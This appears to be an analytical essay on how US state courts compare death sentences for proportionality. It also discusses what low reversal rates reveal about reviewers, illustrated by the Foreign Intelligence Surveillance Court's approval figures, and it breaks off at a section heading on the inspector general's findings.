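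Ohio's court compares a death sentence only with other death sentences, so Brinkman could not have helped his case by pointing to someone who killed three people and received a life sentence. His case is still a poor test of the state's review, because someone who murdered three people might well lose even under the most searching comparison. It is much harder to say the same of Walker. Ohio's record of never finding a sentence disproportionate is better evidence because it covers decades of cases, though it has several possible explanations.

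### Careful selection or a narrow universe

The most favorable explanation is that few excessive sentences reach the courts. Gelman, Liebman and colleagues (2003), in *A broken system*, collected data on all 5,826 death verdicts that 34 states imposed under modern statutes between 1973 and 1995. Those states had more than 300,000 homicides and slightly over 100,000 murder convictions in the same years, so fewer than six in a hundred convictions led to a death sentence. If prosecutors and juries were reserving the penalty for the worst murders, appeal courts would have little to correct. But death sentences were also rare when Stewart and White considered them in *Furman*, and they thought chance determined which of many similar offenders received one. Rarity is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show how many excessive sentences the courts had to find.

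Individual cases give some reason for doubt. Johnson and colleagues came to the subject through their work on Richard Moore's case, so they are not neutral, but the facts they rely on were undisputed. In 1999 Moore walked into a South Carolina convenience store without a gun. The clerk, James Mahoney, had three guns within reach and pointed one at him. They struggled, and Moore got hold of a gun, shot Mahoney dead and took cash from behind the counter. In 2004 the state's supreme court dealt with proportionality in one sentence and cited four other armed robbery cases that had ended in the death penalty.

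Courts later vacated three of the four death sentences in that comparison, and the defendants received life. The fourth man had murdered two people in South Carolina and another in California. Moore went back to the court, which ruled in 2022 that it could consider life sentences too, but upheld his sentence again. According to Johnson and colleagues, the majority did not analyze the wider set of cases and relied on the point that a person can commit armed robbery without bringing a weapon. Justice Hearn, dissenting, thought this missed the difference between a robbery that goes wrong and a planned murder. Hearn cited decisions from courts elsewhere that found death disproportionate for robbers and burglars who, unlike Moore, had arrived armed.

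Moore's case bears on another explanation, that the choice of universe hides excessive sentences. The records of the seven death-only states and of Georgia support this. Georgia's court found a number of sentences disproportionate while it was comparing them with life cases, and later narrowed its universe. An extreme example comes from Washington State, where Gary Ridgway confessed in 2003 to murdering 48 women and the prosecutor agreed not to seek death in return for information about the killings. Kaufman-Osborn notes that most of the ten people then on the state's death row had been convicted of killing one person. A universe limited to death sentences, or even to penalty-phase cases, would exclude Ridgway.

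Including Ridgway would also cause a problem, though. Almost any death sentence looks excessive beside a life sentence for 48 murders, and the prosecutor's reason for sparing him had nothing to do with how culpable he was. A wide universe of cases lets judges notice disparity, but they still have to decide what to make of it. After Moore's second attempt, South Carolina's court had a wider universe but reached the same result. The causation may also run the other way, since judges who do not want to overturn death sentences have a reason to choose a universe in which disparity cannot appear.

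### No federal enforcement

Penny White puts much of the blame on *Pulley*. After that ruling, she argues, state courts too often declared a sentence proportionate and cited earlier decisions without discussing how the cases were similar or different. Leigh Bienen, quoted by Kaufman-Osborn, concluded that most state high courts had reduced the review to "a perfunctory exercise". State courts might feel free to do this because, as Walker's case shows, federal courts ordinarily treat the adequacy of the comparison as a matter of state law, so a prisoner who thinks it was inadequate has to persuade the court that made it.

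The timing only partly fits this explanation. Some courts already reviewed death sentences very thinly before *Pulley*. In 1981 South Carolina's supreme court upheld the death sentences of two half-brothers, J.D. Gleaton and Larry Gilbert, for killing a storeowner in a botched robbery. Its comparison was one sentence long and cited two earlier cases. Other courts kept finding sentences disproportionate when no federal court required them to look. Of eight Florida findings that Johnson and colleagues cite as examples, seven came after *Pulley*, as did all three of Idaho's.

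*Pulley* probably made it easier for states to weaken or repeal their reviews, and Georgia seems to be a clear case. But it cannot explain why South Carolina had no findings of disproportionality before 1984 or why Florida had so many afterwards, so those differences must come from the states themselves.

### Judges who face voters

Many state judges have to win elections, and some have lost their seats over capital cases. Penny White joined Tennessee's supreme court in 1995 and took part in one capital case, *State v. Odom*, in which the court unanimously reversed a death sentence. *Judicial Politics, Death Penalty Appeals, and Case Selection* (Blume and Eisenberg, 1998) explains that existing state law required the reversal. Among other errors, the trial judge had excluded psychological evidence that the statute plainly allowed. White's opponents told voters that she did not consider the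 rape and murder of a 78-year-old woman heinous enough for the death penalty, and she lost her seat. When a reporter asked the governor whether judges should look over their shoulders when making decisions, he answered, "I hope so." White later wrote an article calling for more searching review, so she had a personal history in the dispute when she wrote it.

Blume and Eisenberg describe similar campaigns elsewhere. A Mississippi justice lost in 1992 after critics attacked an opinion in which he had written that the Constitution forbids death for rape where the victim survives, a point the U.S. Supreme Court had settled years earlier. A Nevada justice seeking re-election advertised that he had voted to uphold the death penalty 76 times. In the *Odom* campaign, White's opponents presented a reversal for legal error as a judgment that the murder was not bad enough for death. A judge who finds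 a sentence disproportionate does make that judgment, at least by comparison with other murders, so opponents could make the same attack more easily and the judge would have more trouble answering it.

These stories show that the threat exists, but not how often it changes a decision. Blume and Eisenberg tried to measure that with two sets of data, one covering about 800 direct appeals that state courts decided from 1995 to 1997, the other covering everyone sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 1995. They first had to account for how selectively prosecutors seek death. A prosecutor who seeks it whenever the law allows will send the courts weaker cases than one who seeks it only for people who have murdered before. Judges who review those weaker cases may reverse more often even if they are more afraid of voters. As a measure of prosecutors' selectivity, Blume and Eisenberg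 used each state's rate of death sentences in murder cases.

Neither set of data showed a substantial link between a state's method of choosing judges and how often courts granted relief from death sentences. Allowing for prosecutors' selectivity made no difference. The analysis classed Ohio as a state with nonpartisan judicial elections. The link becomes statistically significant if Ohio is counted as partisan, but is far from significant if Ohio is left out. Because the result can change with the classification of one state, it is weak evidence either way.

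A more suggestive result of theirs comes from the data for 1973 to 1995, which include relief granted by federal courts. States that obtained death sentences at higher rates also had more of them overturned, as one would expect if judges respond to weaker cases. The data on state appeals alone do not show this pattern. Blume and Eisenberg suggest that state judges may have been under pressure to affirm and paid less attention to how serious the murder was, while federal judges, who have life tenure, were freer to respond. But the state appeals span only three years, and the two sets of data differ in other ways.

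Fear of voters is a plausible reason that courts rarely find death sentences disproportionate, but these studies do not measure its effect on comparative review. Both data sets cover relief on every ground, so a reluctance to find sentences disproportionate could easily go unnoticed among the other decisions. Comparing methods of selecting judges also cannot detect a fear of voters that judges share under every method. California does not hold partisan elections for its supreme court, yet voters there removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues in the 1980s after a campaign about the death penalty.

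### Reversals on other grounds

Whatever state judges fear, they overturn death verdicts often. Gelman and colleagues found that 41 percent of the verdicts that had completed a direct appeal fell at that stage. State courts reversed at least 10 percent of the survivors in a second round of review, which deals mainly with errors that the trial record does not reveal. Federal courts then reversed 40 percent of the verdicts that reached a final decision before them. Combining the three rates gives the estimated chance that a death verdict will eventually fall:

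0.41 + (0.59 × 0.10) + (0.53 × 0.40) = 0.68, or 68 percent.

Here 0.59 is the share of verdicts that survive direct appeal, and 0.53 is the share that survive both state stages. The total is a projection because more than half of the verdicts were still under review in 1995. The 41 percent failure rate on direct appeal is observed, so it does not depend on what later happened to the pending cases. It is more than ten times the rate at which courts found sentences disproportionate, although the two counts do not cover the same states and years.

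Critics including Latzer and Cauthen, and separately Hoffmann, objected that repeated reviews let judges reverse on technicalities, and that some judges reverse because they oppose the death penalty. Gelman and colleagues answer the first objection by examining the grounds for reversal. In a sample of about 830 reversals on direct appeal, only one rested on an illegal search or arrest, the usual example of a technicality. The most common ground was a mistaken finding that an aggravating circumstance was present. In the later reviews, about a third of reversals were for incompetent defense lawyers. Reversal on that ground requires a reasonable probability that the outcome would have been different with a competent lawyer.

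They also traced what happened after 257 reversals in the second round. Of those defendants, 82 percent did not receive a new death sentence, and 9 percent were found not guilty. This is fairly strong evidence that the reversals mattered, but weaker evidence that the original sentences were wrong, because prosecutors may settle for a lesser sentence years after the crime to avoid another trial.

Gelman and colleagues respond to the charge that ideology drives reversals by pointing out that elected state judges made about 90 percent of them. They concede that California's supreme court may be an exception. Under Chief Justice Rose Bird it reversed 55 of the 66 death verdicts it reviewed, and under her successor it affirmed 174 of 205, which shows how much can depend on who the judges are. Gelman and colleagues treat both courts as anomalies, and California pulls the national reversal rate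 down because the later court heard three times as many cases.

Frequent procedural reversals could make comparative findings rarer. A court that has found a serious error at trial doesn't need to decide whether the sentence was also excessive, and judges who are uneasy about a sentence may look harder for an error. Blume and Eisenberg make a similar assumption, that the tendency to find legal error is related to how much the defendant seems to deserve death. In the sample of direct-appeal reversals, 41 percent affected only the choice of sentence. If that share holds generally, courts on direct appeal overturned the death sentence but upheld the conviction for about one death verdict in six. Many excessive sentences could therefore have been overturned without a court finding them disproportionate.

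It is less clear whether the death sentences that courts overturn are the excessive ones. Gelman and colleagues found higher reversal rates where death sentences were more common, which suggests that the process removes some of the weaker cases. But Blume and Eisenberg found no such pattern in state direct appeals, the stage at which courts compare a death sentence with those in similar cases.

The Supreme Court of Ohio has also removed a death sentence by judging the individual case. In *State v. Graham* (2020), it upheld the convictions but vacated the death sentence because the aggravating circumstances did not outweigh the mitigating factors. A count of disproportionality findings would not include that decision, even though the court considered the sentence unjustified.

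A reversal for procedural error protects a defendant much less than a finding that the death sentence is disproportionate. Brinkman had already won one appeal. As the Highland County Press reported in *Court upholds death penalty for triple homicide*, a three-judge panel accepted his guilty pleas in 2018 and sentenced him to death, but the supreme court vacated the convictions because the panel had not told him that he was giving up the right to confront witnesses. He pleaded guilty again in November 2022, according to News 5 Cleveland, and a new panel sentenced him to death again.

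## What happened where courts made the comparison more searching?

A few state courts widened the universe of cases they compared, or made the comparison more demanding in other ways, but the results do not fit the expectation that a wider universe would reveal excessive death sentences that a narrow one misses. New Jersey's supreme court built the most elaborate method in the country and, after nearly a decade of using it, had set aside no death sentences as disproportionate, while Florida's court reduced dozens without any special method.

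### New Jersey's database

New Jersey's court applied a salient-factors test, among other tools, to Baldus's database of death-eligible homicides. Justice Vigil (2019) describes the test in a later New Mexico case, *Fry v. Lopez and Allen v. LeMaster*. It sorted murders into thirteen categories by their statutory aggravating factors, then divided each category by other circumstances that made the defendant more or less blameworthy. The court could then see how often murders in the same subdivision had ended in a death sentence. Many subdivisions were bound to be small, because Baldus's original 246 cases would average only about 19 per category before the court divided them further.

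Latzer (2001) argues in *The failure of comparative proportionality review of capital cases* that New Jersey's project took a great deal of time and money and achieved little. It drew the court into disputes with the governor, the legislature and prosecutors. By 2001 the judges were dropping another component of the procedure with each new case, and they had not reversed a single death sentence as disproportionate. Latzer's count covers cases only up to 2001. The court went on to decide *State v. Papasavvas* in 2002, and New Jersey did not abolish the death penalty until 2007.

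Latzer also reports that the statistics often indicated that a death sentence was excessive. If so, the judges were affirming sentences despite these results, and the lack of reversals doesn't show that the method was unable to detect disparity. The judges may have been right to affirm, given how unstable the percentages are in small groups.

Latzer objects, more fundamentally, that the comparison would make no sense even with perfect data. He imagines two equally odious killers, A and B. A is sentenced to death, while B gets life because he testified for the state, the witnesses in A's case were more persuasive, or B's prosecutor opposes the death penalty or cannot spare a good lawyer for a long capital trial. If like cases must be treated alike, A's sentence is disproportionate. Latzer thinks most people would say that B was lucky and that A still deserves his punishment, even if ninety-nine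 other defendants were as lucky as B. In his view, courts that try to equalize punishment by desert cannot succeed, and they commit an injustice each time they set aside a deserved death sentence.

New Jersey's experience cannot establish that much, because it is the record of one method in one state, and courts elsewhere found sentences disproportionate without a database. The review also doesn't have to rank every murderer by how much punishment he deserves. In a 1996 decision that Vigil quotes, Connecticut's supreme court explained that it asked whether the sentence was an aberration among similar cases, and did not require the case under review to be roughly as blameworthy as other capital cases. Judges can sometimes answer that question without measuring exactly how much punishment each defendant deserves. In the Georgia case of Hall and Smith, for example, two men committed the same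 robbery, and the one who fired the fatal shot got life while the other was sentenced to death.

This reply does not answer Latzer's moral claim that an aberrant death sentence is acceptable if the person deserves it, and better evidence can't settle that claim. Someone who accepts it has no reason to want comparative review, however well a court does it, and also has to reject what Stewart and White said in *Furman*.

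### Florida's reductions and Lawrence v. State

Florida's supreme court began comparing death sentences in 1973, although no statute required it to. In *Florida's Removal of Safeguards for Defendants on Death-Row*, Nardoni counts 43 cases in which the court found a death sentence disproportionate, and four more that it sent back or reversed because it had too little information to decide. The count comes from Nardoni's own search of a legal database in April 2021. Wallace and Sorensen counted 55 such findings nationwide between 1975 and April 1996, including some from Florida.

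The Florida court asked whether the murder was among both the most aggravated and the least mitigated. It considered the circumstances as a whole rather than counting factors, and it conducted this review on direct appeal even if the defendant had not raised the issue. Part of the standard concerns the defendant's own culpability and would make sense without comparing cases. The comparative part worked because the court had built up a series of cases in which it had spared defendants from execution.

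Justice Hearn's partial dissent in the South Carolina case of Richard Moore describes several such reversals. In the Florida case *Scott v. State* (2011), a group planned to rob a coin laundry, armed themselves, pistol-whipped a witness and shot the owner dead when he said he had no money. The Florida Supreme Court compared the case with earlier "robbery gone bad" cases in which it had reduced death sentences to life. It saw no evidence of a plan to shoot anyone, so the killing could have been a reaction to the owner's resistance, and it found the death sentence disproportionate. In *Yacob v. State* (2014), the robber had pocketed his gun, taken the money and started for the door when the clerk moved suddenly and he fired. The same court reversed that death sentence too.

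In Florida, each reduced death sentence gave the next defendant a case to cite. Kaufman-Osborn feared the opposite effect, that precedent-seeking would produce a series of affirmed sentences, each used to justify the next.

The Florida Supreme Court ended comparative review in *Lawrence v. State* (2020). A trial judge had vacated Lawrence's death sentence and ordered a new penalty phase. Lawrence was sentenced to death again and argued on appeal that the sentence was disproportionate. The state asked the court to abandon the comparison, and the majority agreed. According to Justia's summary of the holding, Florida's constitution has a conformity clause, which requires judges to interpret the state's ban on cruel and unusual punishment in line with U.S. Supreme Court decisions on the Eighth Amendment. *Pulley* had held that the Eighth Amendment does not require comparative review. The majority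 concluded that Florida's judges could not use that amendment to require the review, and that *Yacob* was wrong to reaffirm the requirement. The legislature could still require the review by statute.

The reasoning is sound if the requirement rested on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but that is open to argument. In the passage of *Yacob* that Nardoni quotes, the court had said that Florida's capital sentencing scheme required the review and that the court's own procedural rules embodied it. Justice Labarga's dissent cited one of those rules, which requires the court to review proportionality in every direct appeal from a death sentence. Labarga also noted that 60 percent of the 25 states then imposing the death penalty required the comparison, including Utah, where the courts made it without a statute. That figure shows that Florida was leaving the majority, but it does not rebut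 the point about the conformity clause, which is unique to Florida. The appeal to the court's own rule is stronger, though a majority willing to overrule a precedent could presumably amend a rule too.

Nothing in this reasoning implies that the 43 earlier findings were mistaken. The majority's objection was to the court's authority to make them.

### South Carolina: a wider universe and the same question

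In 2011, South Carolina's supreme court criticized its own practice of comparing death sentences only with other death sentences, calling it "largely a self-fulfilling prophecy". In *Moore v. Stirling*, Chief Justice Beatty (2022) held that the court may compare a death sentence with any death-eligible case that ended in a conviction and has a record, even if the prosecutor never sought death. If nobody appealed the other case, the defendant has to supply the transcript. Beatty also held that a prisoner can challenge an inadequate comparison as a violation of due process under the state constitution. If Thomas was right in *Walker*, Georgia's prisoners have no similar claim under federal law.

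The court then denied Moore relief. Beatty considered the additional cases Moore had submitted that existed at the time of his first appeal in 2004, but did not discuss them individually. Most of the reasoning concerned the jury's findings that Moore had armed himself during the robbery, shot at a bystander, and committed a murder with three aggravating circumstances, any one of which made him eligible for death. Beatty thought the court could not disregard these findings, and that its task was to make sure the jury's decision was not arbitrary.

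Hearn agreed with widening the universe of comparison cases but thought the majority had answered the wrong question. The statute requires the court to decide separately whether the evidence supports the aggravating circumstances and whether the sentence is disproportionate. If judges answer the second question by citing the jury's findings, the comparison adds nothing, because no jury is asked what happened to other defendants. At oral argument the state had conceded that it could not name any other South Carolina case in which someone who entered a business unarmed received a death sentence. The majority did not discuss this concession. In almost thirteen years on the court, Hearn had voted to affirm all eleven death sentences that had come up on direct appeal.

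By Hearn's count, the court had found none of 77 death sentences disproportionate since 1977. The state saw this as proof that the system worked, while Hearn saw it as a sign that it was broken. Any low reversal rate is compatible with either view. The concession about unarmed robbers is better evidence because it concerns the comparison itself. It isn't conclusive, since Moore got a gun and tried to kill a second person, but a court seriously making the comparison would at least have explained why that outweighed the difference.

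### Washington looks at the whole system

Comparing cases one at a time can miss bias across the whole system, whichever cases a court includes in the comparison. In *State v. Gregory* (2018), Washington's supreme court considered a study of how the state's death penalty had operated as a whole. According to Vigil's summary, the study showed that Black defendants were four and a half times more likely to receive a death sentence than similarly situated white defendants. The court concluded that the state imposed the penalty arbitrarily and with racial bias. It held that a penalty administered this way violated the state constitution's ban on cruel punishment and served no legitimate purpose of punishment. The ruling concerned the death penalty as Washington applied it and did not decide that death is always too severe.

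Washington's statute, worded almost identically to Georgia's, also required the state's court to compare death sentences, but the court decided that this review could not cure the problem. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 4 in 100 white defendants receive a death sentence and that 18 in 100 Black defendants in similar cases do, which is four and a half times the rate. If juries had sentenced Black defendants to death at the same rate as white defendants, about 14 of those 18 would not be on death row. But nothing in the individual files shows which 14, so a court reviewing the sentences one by one might find a plausible justification for each.

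A court persuaded by evidence of disparity can strike down the death penalty or accept the disparity, but it cannot correct the disparity by vacating a few sentences. In *McCleskey*, the U.S. Supreme Court had similar evidence from Georgia and upheld the sentence. Washington's judges were applying their state constitution, so they were free to disagree.

### New Mexico compares again

Two states abolished the death penalty for future murders but kept it for people already under sentence, and then had to decide whether the change entitled those prisoners to a second comparison. New Mexico's 2009 repeal left Robert Fry and Timothy Allen on death row. Fry had kidnapped a stranded woman and killed her during an attempted sexual assault. Allen had kidnapped a seventeen-year-old girl, tried to rape her and strangled her. The state's supreme court had found both sentences proportionate on direct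 appeal.

In 2019 the court reopened the question. Vigil, writing for the court, reasoned that the repeal was a profound change in the state's attitude to the death penalty and that it had closed the set of cases, so the court could now see the whole record. From 1979 to the end of 2007, prosecutors sought death in 211 cases, and nearly half of those ended in plea bargains. Juries reached a penalty phase in 52 cases, counting one tried later, and returned 15 death sentences. The state executed one person, Terry Clark, and only after he had told his lawyers to abandon his appeals. Since the legislature had ordered that no disproportionate death sentence be imposed, Vigil held that the court's duty to check for disproportionality lasted until execution.

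Vigil was unusually frank about the flaws in the court's earlier reviews. Since *Garcia* in 1983, the court had compared a death sentence only with cases that had the same aggravating circumstances, and it had never found one disproportionate. In Allen's first appeal, it had not expressly compared his case with any other. Vigil wrote that the judges had been asking whether the facts could justify death, when the statute required them to ask whether the sentence was disproportionate to others. Hearn made essentially the same complaint about South Carolina three years later, but in dissent.

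The prisoners wanted the New Mexico court to count murders in which prosecutors had not sought death. The court refused, partly because it didn't want to encourage prosecutors to seek death just to keep the set of comparisons large. It continued to compare only cases in which the jury had found an aggravating circumstance, the sentence was life or death, and the outcome had survived appeal. This set was narrower than the one South Carolina would later adopt. But the court did add murders with similar facts to the cases it compares, and it changed the test so that a death sentence is now disproportionate if juries do not generally impose death in similar cases and there is no real justification for the difference.

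Under the old rule, the only case to compare with Fry's was another murder by Fry himself. He had killed a man after kidnapping him with the same accomplice, and the jury had not agreed on a death sentence. Two other defendants, Bedford and Ortega, had each kidnapped and murdered two people and received life sentences. Bedford's victims were locked in the trunk of a car and were most likely still alive when his accomplice set it on fire. Of the four cases with the same aggravating circumstances as Allen's, only Clark's had ended in a death sentence. Clark had raped and killed a nine-year-old while on bond after an earlier conviction for raping a child.

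Fry and Allen had both attempted sexual assault, so the court also looked at murders involving that crime. The opinion lists thirteen. It excludes two of the five death sentences among them, one because a court had vacated it and the other because the defendant had never appealed:

frequency = 3 ÷ 11 = 27 percent.

If the excluded cases are counted, the figure is 5 out of 13, or 38 percent. Juries did not generally choose death with or without them, so this part of the comparison is still well supported.

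The comparison for child victims is shakier. The court counted three cases and one death sentence, Clark's. It left out two other men sentenced to death for killing children, because one died before his appeal and the other had been denied a jury at sentencing. Including both would make it three death sentences in five cases, so death would be the more common sentence, contrary to the court's use of "generally". The court had adopted its rule about appeals in 1983, so it did not invent the exclusion to help Allen. But with so few cases, a rule about which ones count can decide whether a sentence looks normal.

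The court vacated both death sentences and ordered life imprisonment. It did so without a statistical analysis. According to Vigil, Fry and Allen had both implicitly accepted that the court lacked the records and resources for one.

### New Hampshire declines to

New Hampshire abolished the death penalty in 2019, also for future cases only. Its one death row prisoner, Michael Addison, had shot and killed Michael Briggs, a Manchester police officer, in 2006. When the state's supreme court compared his sentence with others in 2015, it looked at cases from other states because New Hampshire had hardly any capital cases of its own. NHPR (2015) reported that the judges used ten cases, from New Jersey, Arizona, Texas and Indiana, although the defense had asked for about 350. Nine of the ten had ended in a death sentence, and the court unanimously found that Addison's was neither excessive nor disproportionate.

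After the repeal, Addison asked for another comparison. A supporting brief from the ACLU of New Hampshire (2025) argued that no American state had ever executed someone under a statute it had since repealed, and that the comparison could guard against racial bias. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *ACLU Files Amicus Brief for New Hampshire's Sole Death Row Prisoner*, the brief also contrasted Addison's case with one tried within months of it, in which the defendant received a life sentence. At the hearing, a lawyer for the state replied that the court's framework did not allow it to compare a defendant with future ones (NHPR, 2026).

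The court dismissed the petition on October 6, 2026. Justice Melissa Countway wrote for all three justices that the legislature could have provided for successive comparisons when it repealed the death penalty, "but it did not". Concord Monitor's *Supreme Court dismisses Michael Addison petition to reconsider death sentence* also reports that the attorney general's office had argued that capital punishment might one day return to the state. Earlier in the year, the state House had rejected a bill to restore it.

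The two courts agreed on more than their results suggest. New Hampshire's statute has the same key wording as New Mexico's, and Vigil cited one of the New Hampshire court's earlier rulings in Addison's case to help interpret it. Vigil also refused to count sentences imposed after the repeal, because no one could receive death by then and including those sentences would make every old death sentence look excessive. So New Mexico's court would have accepted the state's point about future defendants. The courts disagreed about whether a prisoner could have a second comparison, which neither legislature had addressed. New Mexico's judges decided that their duty to compare sentences continued, while New Hampshire's decided that theirs had ended.

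New Mexico's judges had also come to think their first comparisons inadequate, which gave them a reason to look again that New Hampshire's judges may have lacked. Whether New Hampshire's 2015 comparison was adequate depends heavily on how the court narrowed 350 cases to ten. A frequency of 90 percent means little unless the ten were the closest matches. The court might well have upheld Addison's sentence after a second comparison, because juries seem relatively willing to impose death for the murder of a police officer on duty.

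### Does searching review provoke its own removal?

Florida's history suggests that a court may be able to compare death sentences closely only until someone stops it. According to *Yacob*, the state had not challenged the proportionality review requirement for decades, but in *Lawrence* it asked the court to end that requirement. In New Jersey, the elected branches fought the court over its method of review. Meanwhile, South Carolina, which had never set aside a death sentence as disproportionate, still had its review.

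North Carolina is a counterexample. Its supreme court had found at least eight death sentences disproportionate, by Hearn's count. One was in *State v. Benson* (1988), where the judges observed that most robbery murders ended in life sentences and that most of the exceptions involved several victims. The review was still in the state's statute when Nardoni wrote. Florida's judges could abolish theirs because judges had created it, which is why Nardoni wants the Florida legislature to enact one. Eight findings may also have drawn less opposition than 43. Three states are too few to show how much the legal basis mattered and how much the number of reversals did.

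The evidence that searching review can correct individual sentences is much better, because courts in Florida, North Carolina and New Mexico all used it to do so. It is harder to say what made their judges willing. New Mexico's court found no sentence disproportionate in the 26 years between *Garcia* and the repeal. It made its first two findings after the legislature had repealed the death penalty and only two prisoners were left on death row, so the decision could not affect any future prosecution.

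## Can a reviewer that almost never refuses still be a real check?

A reviewer that almost never refuses can be a real check if few excessive decisions reach it, or if the people it reviews avoid making them because they expect to be caught. It may also be approving whatever it receives, and the refusal rate can be the same in each case.

### The arithmetic of a low rate

Write e for the share of decisions that are excessive and d for the share of those that the reviewer catches. The earlier formula for the reversal rate then becomes

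reversal rate = e × d.

A rate of 0.1 percent could come from an excellent reviewer (e = 0.1 percent, d = 100 percent) or from an almost idle one (e = 10 percent, d = 1 percent). For the people affected, the important quantity is the excess that survives review:

excess left standing = e × (1 − d).

This is zero in the first case and 9.9 percent in the second. If someone can estimate it independently, the catch rate follows:

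d = reversal rate ÷ (reversal rate + excess left standing).

For capital cases, someone could estimate the surviving excess by repeating the comparison on death sentences that courts have affirmed.

### Restraint before review

So far the model treats e as fixed, but a reviewer can change it. Anticipatory compliance is restraint by a first decision-maker who expects excess to be caught on review. In the simplest version, the decision-maker holds back when

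chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from the excess.

An official who would gain 10 from an excessive request and lose 100 if caught will not make the request if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent. That chance is d. A stricter reviewer raises d, which deters excessive requests and lowers e, so the reviewer may have fewer requests to refuse.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that 20 percent of decisions would be excessive if nobody reviewed them, and that the gains from excess are spread evenly between nothing and the full cost of being caught. A reviewer who catches a share d of excessive decisions then also deters a share d of them:

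| Catch rate (d) | Decisions still excessive (e) | Reversal rate | Excess left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 19.8 percent | 0.2 percent | 19.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.002 percent |

The best and worst reviewers have the same reversal rate, and mediocre ones reverse most often. A rising rate could therefore mean either that a lax reviewer has become stricter or that a strict one is becoming lax.

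Anticipatory compliance requires the first decision-maker to know roughly what the reviewer will reject and to have a reason to avoid rejection. These conditions may not hold. If a refusal only means rewriting the request, it may be sensible to ask for too much at first and see what gets through.

### A court that approved 99.97 percent of requests

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a good test of the model because it refuses so rarely. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether federal agencies may wiretap or search people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Its eleven federal judges take turns on duty, each for a week at a time. To approve surveillance of an individual, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For this court, an excessive decision is a request that goes beyond what the law allows.

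According to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges refused 11:

refusal rate = 11 ÷ 33,900 = 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,100.

The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such figures leave out most of the court's work. The government normally submits a proposed application a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government. The government can then strengthen the application, narrow it, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. The official statistics counted only final applications, so a request the government dropped after a warning from the judge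 did not appear as a refusal.

The court then began to count the changes. From July through September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted, either to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted. According to the *2013 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Report*, the court did not refuse, in whole or in part, any of the 1,588 applications the government made that year that included electronic surveillance.

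This figure is good evidence against the claim that the judges sign whatever they receive, but weaker evidence that they restrain excess. Walton acknowledged that it can be a matter of judgment whether a change is substantive and whether the court alone caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of pushback lay behind it. An extra paragraph of evidence and the removal of a target would each count as one change.

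Since 2015 the law has required a fuller count, as explained on the page for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now treats a request as refused if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. The Department of Justice (2026) gives both sets of figures for 2025. By its own count of applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, the government filed 254 final applications. The court approved surveillance in all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance and modified eight of the proposed orders. By the Administrative Office's count, the court received 257 proposed applications, granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three in full:

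share changed or refused = (82 + 15 + 3) ÷ 257 = 39 percent.

By this count, the court refused 1.2 percent of applications in full, more than thirty times the historical rate, though much of that gap may come from the new definition. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in its entire history before President Trump took office. That comparison calls for the same caution, because the count for most of those earlier years omitted requests that the government had quietly dropped.

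### Why the government files winners

Clarke argues that the approval rate was never good evidence against the court. Applications take time, and losing embarrasses lawyers who have to face the same judges again. An agency that has filed thousands of applications knows what the court accepts, and in doubtful cases the judge signals the likely answer in advance. The government therefore has little reason to file applications it expects to fail.

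This argument explains the low refusal rate but doesn't show that the court is strict. If judges are predictable, an agency can learn what they accept and win nearly every time, whether they are strict or lax. In his interview with Masters, *Has the FISA Court Gone Too Far?*, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman makes the stronger claim that the government holds back weak applications to protect its credibility with the court. He adds that most of the scrutiny happens inside the executive branch before a judge sees anything. If he is right, e is low, but the approval rate can't confirm it.

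Defenders also point to the judges who approve ordinary criminal wiretaps. Walton noted that they refused only five of 13,593 requests from 2008 through 2012. For 2016, emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017) compares their two refusals in 3,170 requests (0.06 percent) with the surveillance court's eight in 1,485 (0.5 percent). But the surveillance court's eight could include requests that the government dropped after a warning, and the comparison is unfair if the wiretap figures leave those out. Clarke's figures for the longer period from 1968 to 2012 instead imply that judges refused 0.07 percent of 50,419 wiretap requests, about twice the surveillance court's historical rate. Whether ordinary judges refuse less often therefore depends on the years compared and on how officials count refusals.

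The evidence is clearer that one-sided requests by experienced government lawyers nearly always succeed. Clarke also found approval rates of 99.6 percent for delayed-notice search warrants, about 90 percent for emergency restraining orders in Connecticut domestic abuse cases, and 92 percent for requests to re-examine a patent. The lower rates fit the model reasonably well, because someone seeking a restraining order usually has no long record of past rulings to learn from. But those procedures differ in other ways, and a judge can later hear the other side.

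### Only the government is heard

The surveillance court hears only the government when it considers an ordinary application. The target usually doesn't know about the surveillance, so can't tell the judge if the application is wrong. According to Walton, only one nongovernmental party had argued against a government directive on its merits before the court by mid-2013. That was Yahoo, which had refused to comply with directives issued in 2007. Congress has since provided for outside lawyers in some cases.

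Ordinary wiretap applications are one-sided too, but prosecutors often use the recordings at a trial, where the defendant can challenge them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) points out that foreign intelligence orders have generally escaped that later challenge. It also explains that the court relies on the government's declaration that its facts are sound. So a judge can catch an excessive request only if the application itself gives some sign of the problem:

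d = share of excess visible in the application × share of visible excess that the judge acts on.

A judge who acts on every visible problem still catches only 20 percent of excessive requests if the other 80 percent look sound on paper. The court's defense, which cites its staff analyses and the 24.4 percent figure, concerns the second factor, how often the judge acts on visible problems. NPR raised a concern about the same factor, that staff who may meet government lawyers two or three times a week could become more inclined to approve requests. Better judges, or staff who kept more distance from those lawyers, would improve the second factor but would do little about facts that the FBI left out.

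### What the inspector general found

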